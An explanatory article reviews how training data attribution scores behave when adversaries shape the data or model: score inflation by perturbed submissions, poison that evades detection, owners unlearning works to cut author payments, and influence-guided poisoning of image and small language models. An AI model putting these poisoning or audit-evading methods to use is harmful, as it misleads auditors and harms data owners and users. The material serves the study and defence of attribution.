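# Can training data attribution stay reliable when adversaries shape the training set?

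## What attribution scores measure and who gains by changing them

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training set contributed to a particular output, such as a spam filter's verdict on one email or a paragraph that a language model wrote in the style of a particular novelist. Researchers call this output the query, and an attribution method gives every training example a score for it. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled data and to understand odd predictions. Security researchers use them to look for poisoned examples, which someone has added or altered to make the trained model misbehave. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers, attribution companies and collecting societies who want to pay authors according to how strongly their books influenced a model's output.

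People first used attribution scores for debugging, and someone debugging their own model has no reason to manipulate the scores. But once people use the scores to decide who gets paid or who is responsible for a bad output, several parties have a stake in the result, and some of them supply the data or train the model.

### Loss, gradient, checkpoint, retraining

For the spam filter, a training example is one email with its correct label. The filter is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that computes the probability that an email is spam. The loss measures how wrong that output is on one example. It is close to zero when the filter assigns a very high probability to the correct label, and large when it assigns a very high probability to the wrong one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the training set small.

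Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each against the average gradient of a small batch of examples. The gradient of the loss on an example gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Two properties of gradients matter for nearly every method below. First, an example that the model already handles with confidence has a small gradient, so it hardly moves the weights. Second, when the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, a small step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other.

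The training program periodically saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint. Retraining means running the program again from the start, usually with some change to the data.

### A score is the answer to a "what if" question

How much a training email contributed to a spam filter's verdict depends on what the filter is compared with. The most natural comparison is with a filter trained without that email. Suppose the original filter gives a shop's newsletter a 90 per cent chance of being spam, and the one trained without the email gives it 60 per cent. The email's leave-one-out effect on the newsletter's score is then 30 percentage points.

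This definition is simple, but measuring the effect takes many training runs. Training starts from random weights and takes the batches in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and this noise can easily hide the effect of one example among thousands. Researchers therefore have to repeat the comparison many times and average the results. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution efficient enough for large models, measures the true effects of 50 training examples this way. For each of 50 random seeds, it compares one model trained on all the data with 50 models that each leave out one example, which takes 2,550 training runs in total. Doing this for every document used to train a large language model is impractical. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that exact measurement is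 also provably hard in the worst case. The scores people use in practice are therefore estimates.

Estimates of what, though? Leave-one-out is only one possible comparison. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a score has no definite meaning until one has settled three things:

- the behaviour measured. This could be the loss on the query, the logit (the raw number a model computes for a label before converting it to a probability), or the margin by which the logit of the right label beats its strongest rival;
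- the change made to the data. One can delete the example, or keep it and count it slightly more heavily;
- the training process assumed to follow. One can retrain from scratch, take a single further step from the finished weights, or let the finished model settle at the nearest new optimum.

In symbols, the influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right],$$

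where $B$ is the behaviour, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the actual model, $\theta_k$ for the weights that the chosen change and training process would have produced, and the expectation averages over the randomness in training.

Li and colleagues tested how much these choices change the ranking. They used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, because the model is simple enough to compute the different versions without the usual approximations. With a mild penalty on large weights, it has exactly one best set of weights, so retraining adds no noise. They trained on 20,000 images, ranked 1,000 candidate training images for each of 1,000 queries, and changed one choice at a time. As a check, they repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement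 between two rankings that is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change to the data | removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change to the data | removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
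| Training process | one step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | one step and settling at a new optimum | 0.043 | 0.058 |

A τ of 0.408 means that about 30 per cent of pairs of training images swap places when attribution is computed for the logit instead of the loss, with the same model, data and query. The ordering based on a single step is almost unrelated to the ordering based on full convergence to the new optimum. The CIFAR-10 figures for removal need more caution because a neural network has no unique optimum to return to, so part of the near-zero agreement may come from optimiser drift. The FashionMNIST figures do not have that problem.

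Two attribution methods can produce incompatible lists of responsible training examples and both be right, because they concern different hypothetical changes. An auditor therefore can't treat disagreement between methods as evidence of tampering without first checking that the behaviour, change and training process match. A party who dislikes a ranking can also easily dispute it, since another defensible specification may well produce a different one. Approximation error adds to the problem. Even with the specification held constant, Li and colleagues found that low-compute estimates drifted away from the exact answer as the assumed change grew larger.

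### Four families of methods

Influence functions estimate how a finished model's behavior on the query would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less and the model then settled at its new optimum. The estimate uses the gradients and the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends around the final weights). Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

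TracIn scores a training example using several checkpoints from the training run. At each checkpoint, it measures how well the example's gradient matches the query's and multiplies the result by the step size. The score is the sum of these products.

Datamodels estimate attribution scores experimentally. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a regression that predicts each model's output on the query from the examples it was trained on. An example's coefficient in the regression is its score. TRAK approximates these scores with compressed gradients and needs far fewer trained models.

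Shapley-based valuation borrows a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. It scores a training example, or a whole data provider, by the average improvement from adding it to groups of other contributors of every size. The Shapley value is one of the semivalues, which differ in how much weight they give to small and large groups. These methods usually measure improvement in the model's overall accuracy, so they are better suited to setting payments than to explaining a single output.

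### What it takes to call a score reliable

A payment scheme that rewards the top hundred contributors needs the correct ranking, but it still works if every score is too small by the same factor. The common research tests suit it fairly well. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists three that do not depend on the application: correlation with true leave-one-out effects, the linear datamodeling score, and brittleness, which measures how readily a prediction flips when the top-ranked examples are removed. They typically take hundreds or even thousands of retrainings. The most popular is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, a researcher retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, predicts each outcome by adding up the attribution scores for that subset, and takes the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. In *Better Training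 Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a more careful way of computing influence functions reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. On one convolutional network (a standard design for images), the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for an established approximation. A good method therefore gets the ordering moderately right on honest data. However, these scores measure accuracy on sums over large random subsets, while the payments depend only on the top of the ranking.

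An investigator who wants to know whether an example mattered at all needs the size of its effect, which influence functions are known to underestimate. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data from logistic regressions on images, email and sound recordings, then refitted the models. Influence functions typically underestimated the resulting change. This happens when a model has about as many weights as training examples, or more, which is common in neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added wrongly labelled pictures to the training set of a classifier for trucks and cars. The estimates again tended to understate the effect of removing the poisoned picture, so an investigator relying on them could have judged it harmless.

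For anyone cleaning up a model, the most important test is to delete the top-ranked data, retrain, and see whether the behaviour has gone. A largely correct ranking can still fail this test. If 500 examples teach a model the same unwanted behaviour, deleting the 50 highest-ranked may change nothing. Removal sometimes works very well, as it did for one backdoor planted in a language model that Li and colleagues studied. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

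These results all come from data that nobody had shaped to mislead the score. An average correlation of 0.5 gives little assurance against an adversary, who needs the score to be wrong in only a few cases and can choose which ones.

### The provider who inflates credit

In a payment scheme, a high score is worth money. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets up a scheme in which suppliers contribute data in rounds and the developer retrains the model each time. For every image in a validation set, each of the 100 highest-scoring training examples earns its supplier a fixed amount. One dishonest supplier contributes 100 images of handwritten digits to a training set of about 11,000. The supplier can't see the other suppliers' data, the validation set, the model's weights or the scores, but can submit images to the previous round's model, see its predictions,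 and slightly alter the new images without changing their labels.

The supplier's alterations raised its share of the payments from 0.98 per cent to 6.31 per cent when the developer scored a logistic regression with influence functions. Random noise of the same strength left the share at 0.97 per cent, so the gain came from the choice of alterations. The attack also worked against TRAK and Data Shapley, though the gain was sometimes much smaller. Against TRAK on a larger image network, the share rose from 0.95 to 1.76 per cent.

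A supplier also chooses how many copies of its data to submit and under how many names. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes suppliers who duplicate their best examples, submit paraphrases of them, or spread one dataset over several accounts. In the paper's simplest case, one of two equal suppliers registers as two people and raises its Shapley payment from 1/2 to 2/3 without adding any data.

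### The poisoner who hides the cause

When the query is a harmful output, a high score makes a training example suspect, so the attacker wants a low one. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the example of a retailer who tries to make a spam filter reject all of a competitor's emails. Such an attacker typically controls a small part of the training set, perhaps 1 per cent. To be safe, Hammoudeh and Lowd assume the attacker knows any pretrained starting weights and, where it helps, the training settings and the clean data, and lacks only the random seed. The defender has the training set but no separate data known to be clean.

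In one demonstration, they mixed 150 pictures of handwritten zeros, standing in for poison, into 10,000 ordinary photographs, trained a classifier, and asked which training examples were responsible for its predictions on new handwritten digits. The zeros are the obvious answer to a human, but existing estimators, including TracIn and influence functions, consistently failed to rank them near the top, because they give low scores to examples that a model has learned with confidence. Effective poison tends to be learned with confidence too, so it may stay hidden even if the poisoner makes no attempt to deceive the score.

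### The participant who shifts blame

Someone may also want to lower the scores of other people's data. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) considers a market where owners share samples of their data in advance to help value everyone's data. A malicious owner can put poisoned examples into their sample, designed to lower the value assigned to other owners' data, without altering that data.

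Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found a related effect in federated learning, where institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. One participant mixed a small amount of synthetic data into its local training. It saw the shared model in every round and could work out the general type of scoring, but it had no access to the other participants' data. Its score rose, most of the honest participants' shares fell, and the shared model's accuracy stayed about the same. The attack was designed to raise the attacker's own score, so the others' losses were a by-product, and losing credit is less serious than being accused. Still, Gao and colleagues warn that systems relying on such scores may "misidentify harmful actors". *UTrace* (2024), which describes a tool for tracing poisoned data to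 its owner, treats false accusations as a main design concern because an innocent owner could face legal consequences.

### The owner who doctors the model

The remaining adversary is the model's owner, who leaves the training data and the score calculation unchanged but trains a slightly different model. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tested this attack in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. The owner knew the data, the formula for the score and the test images that would be used to compute the scores, and tried to make a randomly chosen training image the most influential. With test accuracy within three percentage points of a normally trained model's, the attack succeeded for 64 per cent of the chosen images on CIFAR-10, 74 per cent on a set of everyday objects and 88 per cent on a set of pet photographs. The models were linear classifiers on top of a ready-made image network,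 which are much easier to steer precisely than a whole language model.

Keating and colleagues gave the owner far less information. Their developer of a small language model does not know which attribution method an independent auditor will use and never sees a score. The auditor holds authentic copies of the books and examines the deployed model. The developer trains the model further on the authors' works, for which it must pay, and makes it partly unlearn the out-of-copyright ones, which cost nothing. In one case, George Lucas's share of each dollar under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10, although the model still wrote *Star Wars*-like text, which TRAK attributed to Shakespeare. In the main experiment, with 15 of 20 books counted as paid works, the strongest version of the attack cut the authors' payments by 62.5 per cent under TRAK and by 16.7 per cent under LoGra, another gradient-based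 method. It also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen passages of the authors' books from 68 to 48 per cent. A milder version cut the TRAK payments by 36 per cent and left that accuracy at 58 per cent.

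## Influence functions and the extra credit given to unusual examples

An influence function replaces retraining with a product of three terms, and a data supplier has considerable control over one of them.

### Deriving the score

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the model has weights $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

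$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

At the minimum the average loss is flat, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now give example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum moves to $\hat\theta + \Delta$, and the slope has to vanish there too:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0.$$

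For a small shift, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second term is approximately $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The weights move against the example's gradient, as they would in an ordinary training step, but the inverse Hessian rescales the move. The weights move less in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and further in directions where it is nearly flat.

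The last step brings in the query $q$, whose loss changes by about $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top \Delta$. Removing $z$ altogether amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so removal changes the query's loss by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

From left to right, the terms are the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. A positive value means that the query's loss would rise without the example, so the example was helping. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

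A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, far too many to store for a neural network. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) avoided building the Hessian by solving for the product of its inverse and the query gradient once per query, then multiplying the result by each training gradient. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks in general. On a small image network that had not finished converging, the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86.

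### Why unusual examples score high

The influence formula is linear in the training gradient, so if an example's gradient doubles in length and keeps its direction, its score doubles for every query.

In logistic regression, that gradient is the example's input multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. If the inputs of two training emails match the query equally well, but the model is 99 per cent sure of the right label for one and 60 per cent sure for the other, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.40, so the second email scores forty times as high. Outliers can therefore dominate the fitted weights, as Koh and Liang pointed out. The multiplier also explains why well-learned poison scores low. A developer can exploit it by altering the model instead of the data, since further training on an author's books shrinks the books' gradients.

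An example can also be unusual in its input. If its gradient points in a direction in which the rest of the data hardly vary, the inverse Hessian amplifies that gradient, because moving the parameters in that direction would raise the loss on few other examples.

Statisticians knew that unusual data points can have extra influence long before anyone paid for data by influence. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of how much each point contributes to a fitted regression. It combines the point's prediction error with a term that grows as its inputs become more unusual. A large value is a reason to recheck the point, which may be a recording error.

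Machine-learning researchers still use influence this way. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random tenth of the emails in a spam data set, then ranked every email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in that order uncovered the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) applied a closely related quantity to CIFAR-10 after a tenth of the labels had been corrupted. The top-scoring fifth of the images contained 94.1 per cent of the wrong labels.

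A payment scheme takes a close relative of the number that a statistician would treat as a warning and pays out on it.

### A model that predicts the mean

The effect is easiest to see in a model with one weight. Suppose the training data are 100 numbers and the model always predicts the same value $m$, with loss $\tfrac12(x-m)^2$ on each number $x$. The best $m$ is the mean. The gradient on $x$ is $m-x$, so a number far from the mean has a large gradient, and the Hessian is 1. The influence formula predicts that removing $x$ shifts the mean by $(m-x)/100$, while the exact shift is $(m-x)/99$.

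Suppose the model is the mean of 100 numbers, the mean is 0, and one supplier owns a number equal to 1. Removing that number would shift the mean by $-1/99$, or about $-0.010$. If the supplier changes the 1 to a 5, the mean rises only to 0.04, but the effect of removing the number grows almost fivefold, to $(0.04-5)/99$, or about $-0.050$. The effects of removing other people's numbers hardly change. For a number at $-1$, the effect goes from 0.0101 to 0.0105.

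The higher score correctly measures influence. The 5 shifts the mean nearly five times as far as the 1 did, and a developer who retrained the model without each example in turn would measure the same increase. A more accurate influence estimate would therefore be no defence, because the problem is treating a large effect on the model as a valuable contribution to it.

How much the supplier earns depends on the payment rule. Suppose the 100 numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer pays for the ten highest-scoring numbers on each query (a new number to predict). For a query above the mean, the largest training numbers are the most helpful because they pull the prediction up. A 1 ranks about sixteenth, so the supplier gets nothing for it. A 5 ranks first for every query above the mean, or about half of all queries, so the supplier receives roughly 5 per cent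 of all payments for it. For queries below the mean, the 5 is the most harmful number in the set, but the rule has no penalties. If the developer instead added up positive and negative scores over all queries, the 5's scores would roughly cancel.

### The payment scheme that Wang and colleagues attacked

Wang and colleagues tested this weakness on real models in work presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In their scheme, the developer pays data suppliers in rounds, which would suit a recommender system or a language model that needs regular updates. In most of the image experiments, the dishonest supplier joins in the second round, after the developer has trained a model on 10,000 examples from the first. The second round adds 900 honest examples and 100 from the dishonest supplier.

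The rounds matter because the supplier can practise on an earlier model. Wang and colleagues assume that nearly all of the new training set comes from the old one, and that the developer draws the validation examples, which serve as queries, from the same distribution each time. What the supplier learns about the old model should then mostly hold for the next one.

The developer pays only for the top $K=100$ training examples per validation example because small scores are the least reliable. If $A$ is the dishonest supplier's data and $V$ the validation set, the supplier's share of the money is

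$$c(A) = \frac{1}{K|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\left(\text{number of examples from } A \text{ in the top } K \text{ for } v\right).$$

The supplier never sees the scores, and what it does know differs between the two attacks.

In the Shadow Attack, the supplier knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains, but can't query the model. The supplier trains 50 stand-in models on similar data plus its own contribution, then alters its examples so that their gradients align more strongly with the gradients of stand-in validation examples. This alignment is a crude influence score that omits the inverse Hessian, but it works as a guide because the attribution methods the developer is likely to use also multiply a training gradient by a query gradient.

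The Outlier Attack needs only the old model's predictions, not the data or the training recipe. The supplier looks for small changes to an example that make the model less confident of the correct label. Inputs changed this way are called adversarial examples, and attackers normally use them to fool a finished model. Here the supplier puts them into the training set, where their high loss tends to produce a large gradient and so a large score. Mislabelling an example would also raise its loss, but mislabelled data are easier to spot, and they usually harm the model and earn negative scores.

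This plan could fail because the supplier raises the altered examples' loss under the old model, but the developer computes payments on a new model, and training on those examples might have lowered their loss again. A theorem by Wang and colleagues limits this effect for influence functions. If $k$ of the $n$ training examples change, every score on the retrained model stays within order $k/n$ of the score the same example would have had on the old model. The proof first shows that changing one example moves the best weights by at most order $1/n$. The gradients and the Hessian then change by amounts of the same order, and so does their product. Similarly, changing one of 100 numbers by 4 moved their mean by 0.04.

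The theorem requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, so it covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights but not neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental. It also does not specify the constant, and $k/n$ is about 9 per cent with 1,000 new examples out of 11,000.

### What the altered examples earned

Wang and colleagues ran five main experiments using three attribution methods. The table gives the dishonest supplier's percentage share of payments before and after the alterations.

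| Data and model | Attribution method | Altered examples | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), logistic regression | Influence function | 100 | 0.98 → 4.77 | 0.98 → 6.31 |
| A smaller set of digits, simple neural network | Data Shapley | 30 | 1.52 → 4.35 | 1.12 → 2.18 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 100 | 1.12 → 4.67 | 1.12 → 6.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 100 | 0.95 → 2.13 | 0.95 → 1.76 |
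| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 20 | not run | 0.35 → 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues report that the Shadow Attack multiplied the supplier's share by 2.1 to 4.6 and the Outlier Attack by 1.9 to 6.4, though their printed shares imply a maximum of 4.9 for the Shadow Attack. The Shadow Attack's lowest ratio, 2.1, comes from a variant tested on CIFAR-10 in which the stand-in models had a different design from the developer's. The supplier's share still rose to 1.96 per cent in that test.

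The paper gives each new share as a percentage of the old one, so "643%" means 6.4 times the original payment, an increase of 543 per cent, and "185%" means an increase of 85 per cent.

The Outlier Attack's gains were more widespread in some settings than in others. With logistic regression, it put more of the supplier's images into the top 100 for 98 per cent of validation images. The figure was 56 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 39 per cent for the Shakespeare model. The attack could also change an individual example's ranking a great deal. One digit was in the top 100 for no validation images before the attack, but a barely visible alteration put it there for 105 of them.

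Part of this gain may have come from disturbing the images at all, rather than from the particular alterations chosen. Random noise of matching strength gained the supplier nothing with logistic regression and raised the share only from 1.12 to 1.17 per cent for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, noise alone raised it from 0.95 to 1.25 per cent, which is more than a third of the Outlier Attack's gain there and a quarter of the Shadow Attack's. The figures have no error bars, so the 1.25 could partly be chance, but the CIFAR-10 result is clearly weaker evidence that the attacks' design matters than the results on digits are.

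Keeping the model's weights secret did little to protect the developer. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model for comparison, the share reached 6.49 per cent for logistic regression, hardly more than the 6.31 per cent from queries alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached 2.22 per cent with full access.

Switching to another attribution method didn't help either. On the smaller set of digits, Wang and colleagues scored the same kinds of altered data three ways:

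| Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1.52 → 4.35 | 1.12 → 2.18 |
| Influence function | 4.96 → 10.04 | 1.86 → 4.42 |
| TRAK | 3.92 → 9.36 | 1.60 → 4.12 |

Influence functions and TRAK are expected to agree because TRAK multiplies an example's score by one minus the probability of its correct label, so it also favours examples that the model predicts poorly. Data Shapley's agreement is more surprising because it uses no gradients. It probably agrees because an unusual example really does change the model more, as in the case of the mean of 100 numbers, and Data Shapley measures that change by retraining.

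Wang and colleagues also tested two changes to the developer's procedure that might have weakened the attacks. The first was data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or distorted copies of each image to the training set. It cut the Outlier Attack's multiplier from 6.4 to 2.9 for logistic regression but raised it for the two networks, from 1.9 to 5.3 on CIFAR-10. The second was to pay only for validation images that the model classifies correctly, but the supplier's share still grew by factors between 2.1 and 8.4.

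More training data did not reliably dilute the effect. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the supplier altered 100 of 60,000 images. The Outlier Attack raised the supplier's share from 0.09 to 0.56 per cent, and the Shadow Attack raised it to 1.81 per cent, about twenty times the starting figure. The starting share was so small that even this increase involves relatively little money.

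### How far these results reach

The models were small by current standards. The largest image network was ResNet-18, and the language model had four layers and processed text one character at a time. The supplier altered between 20 and 100 examples. We can't infer from these experiments how much a publisher would gain by altering a thousand books in a commercial model's training set. Still, there is some reason to expect the outlier effect to persist in larger models. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work on LoGra, which found that passages with very large gradients can dominate influence scores, especially in language models, because a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens.

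The payment rule matters as much as the size of the model. If the developer pays only for the top-ranked examples, a moderate rise in score earns money once it lifts an example past the threshold, and a negative score costs the example's owner nothing. Paying in proportion to signed scores might remove much of the reward for being an outlier, as it does in the model of the mean. But the developer would then also pay for the many small scores that the top-ranks rule was meant to exclude as unreliable. Wang and colleagues did not test a proportional rule.

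They did not test any purpose-built defence. An obvious one is to use the old model to reject new submissions with an unusually high loss or self-influence (an example's influence on its own loss). The encouraging figure of 94.1 per cent for wrong labels on CIFAR-10 comes from random labelling errors, whereas the dishonest supplier's examples have correct labels, and the supplier can adjust them if it knows about the filter. A strict filter would also reject honest but rare data, such as an uncommon style of handwriting, and these may be the examples a developer most needs to buy.

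Li, Li and Chen take a different approach to protection by computing, for each TRAK score, an interval meant to contain the score under any sufficiently small shift in the training distribution. If the intervals of two training examples don't overlap, the method certifies their order. On CIFAR-10, with only the last layer of the network trained, it certified 68.7 per cent of pairs, compared with none when they measured shifts by ordinary distance.

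But the interval describes how an example's score responds to changes in the rest of the data. If a supplier alters the example itself before submitting it, the developer will compute an interval around the inflated score. Stability may even help the supplier, since an attack prepared on the old model works on the new one because scores change little from one round to the next, as the theorem of Wang and colleagues shows. Li, Li and Chen did not test their method against these attacks. Gao and colleagues observed in 2026 that research on attribution still rarely considers participants who manipulate their scores while keeping the model useful.

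### The same formula as a guide for poisoning

The supplier in Wang and colleagues' work wants only a higher score, but a poisoner can use the same mathematics to change the model's behaviour. The influence formula predicts how a query's loss changes when a training example is given more weight. Differentiating the formula again, with respect to the example's input, shows which small change to the example would raise the query's loss fastest.

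In their 2017 paper, Koh and Liang retrained the top layer of a ready-made image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of those 591, they looked for an alteration to the training set, invisible to the eye, that would make the model get it wrong. Altering one training picture was enough for 57 per cent of them, altering two was enough for 77 per cent, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

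The model is uncertain about ambiguous training pictures, so their gradients are large, which gives them high influence scores and also made them the best targets. One picture contained both a dog and a fish, and the model gave it the lowest confidence of any training picture. By altering only that picture, Koh and Liang flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. They expected such attacks to become harder with more training data. They also noted that the alterations barely changed the pixels but greatly changed the network's internal features, where a defender might be able to detect them.

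In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on more data and trained the whole network. They altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images to push a small network towards a chosen wrong answer on one test image, then repeated the last of ten passes through the data. Across 2,000 trials covering every possible target class, the target's probability rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The target was the model's top answer in 37 per cent of trials, up from 10 per cent. The effect generally faded when they retrained for longer, as one would expect from a formula that describes small changes around a finished model.

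The attack was much weaker on language. Rosser and colleagues took a model of 8 million weights trained on children's stories and altered 100 documents to make one animal's name more likely in place of another's. The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the ranking of the two names flipped at only about 0.1 per cent of positions. They conclude that there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining or the fine-tuning that follows it.

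Influence scores can still help find examples that steer a language model's behaviour, even when they poorly predict the effects of deleting or reweighting those examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports experiments on four open-weight models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. The researchers used influence functions to pick the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples with the most positive or most negative estimated effect on the model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight, the kind of change that influence functions are supposed to predict, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in the same examples made the models decline such questions more or less often, as intended, and generally had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. This method could help a developer correct a model's behaviour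 or help someone with write access to the fine-tuning data damage it.

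## TracIn and the low scores given to well-learned poison

Influence functions use only the finished model, and by the end of training, poison that worked usually has very small gradients. TracIn also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the model was still learning the poison, and this helps, but less than one might expect.

### Following the query's loss through training

Garima Pruthi introduced TracIn in 2020 with Liu, Kale and Sundararajan, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The idea is simplest when training uses one example per step. After each step, one measures the change in the query's loss and credits any fall to the example just used, or debits any rise. The credits minus the debits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

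Nobody knows the queries in advance, so the training program can't record these changes as it goes. TracIn estimates them instead. A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of example $z$ lowers the loss on query $q$ by about $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients. Adding up the steps whose batch $B_t$ contained $z$ gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t),$$

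where $b$ is the number of examples in a batch and $\theta_t$ stands for the weights just before step $t$. On a small network for handwritten digits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

The sum still needs the weights from every step, so in practice people use a checkpoint version. During training, the program saves the weights $\theta_i$ and the step size $\eta_i$ at $k$ moments, and nothing else. When a query arrives, the investigator loads each checkpoint in turn, computes the query's gradient and the gradient of every training example, and adds up the products:

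$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i).$$

This formula can score any example, including one the model never trained on, so a high score doesn't prove that the example was in the training set.

TracIn also differs from the leave-one-out effect in how it treats copies. If an example appears twice in the training set, deleting one copy may change nothing, so both copies have a leave-one-out effect near zero. TracIn still assigns influence to each copy. This should help in finding poison, which often consists of many similar examples.

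### How learning an example lowers its score

The multiplier in a logistic regression's gradient falls as the model learns an example. It is 0.5 when the model gives the example's label a probability of 0.5, and 0.001 when the probability is 0.999. For the same query, an example at 0.999 therefore scores 500 times lower than an equally aligned one at 0.5, even if the example at 0.999 caused the model's behavior.

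Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They proved that for models with a single output and the usual losses, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient at that output. The pattern generally holds with several classes, though there are exceptions.

TracIn gives well-learned poison an especially low score because the query's gradient shrinks along with the poison's. An investigator asks why the model gave a particular answer, so the relevant loss is the loss on that answer, and a successful attack makes the model confident in it. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to the labels of both a poisoned email and the query at the first checkpoint and 0.999 at every later one, while it assigns 0.7 to the label of an ambiguous clean email throughout. If the step sizes and alignments are equal, the first checkpoint contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the poison's score and 0.3 × 0.5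 = 0.15 to the clean email's. Each later checkpoint adds 0.000001 for the poison and 0.0003 for the clean email. The poison ranks higher only because of the first checkpoint. If the program had saved that checkpoint slightly later, after the model had learned the poison, the clean email would have scored 300 times as high as the poison.

Pruthi and colleagues noticed the same fading in ordinary training. Late checkpoints were less informative because the loss had flattened and the gradients were small, so they recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast. They also saw the outlier effect. Training examples that the model got wrong had strongly positive or negative scores for many unrelated queries, so they filtered these out before displaying the top-ranked examples for a text classifier and an image classifier.

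### Zeros labelled as aeroplanes

In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd placed 150 handwritten zeros among 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, and labelled every zero "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros did little better than chance on handwritten digits, while those trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so the added zeros clearly caused that result. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks with the zeros and, for each, ranked the training examples by their influence on the prediction for a new zero.

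The measure of success is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all 150 zeros rank above every photograph and about 0.015 for a random order. The table's last column gives the results after a repair described below. Representer points, a method not otherwise covered here, use only the network's last layer.

| Method | Original score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
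| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn, step by step | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.309 | 0.977 |

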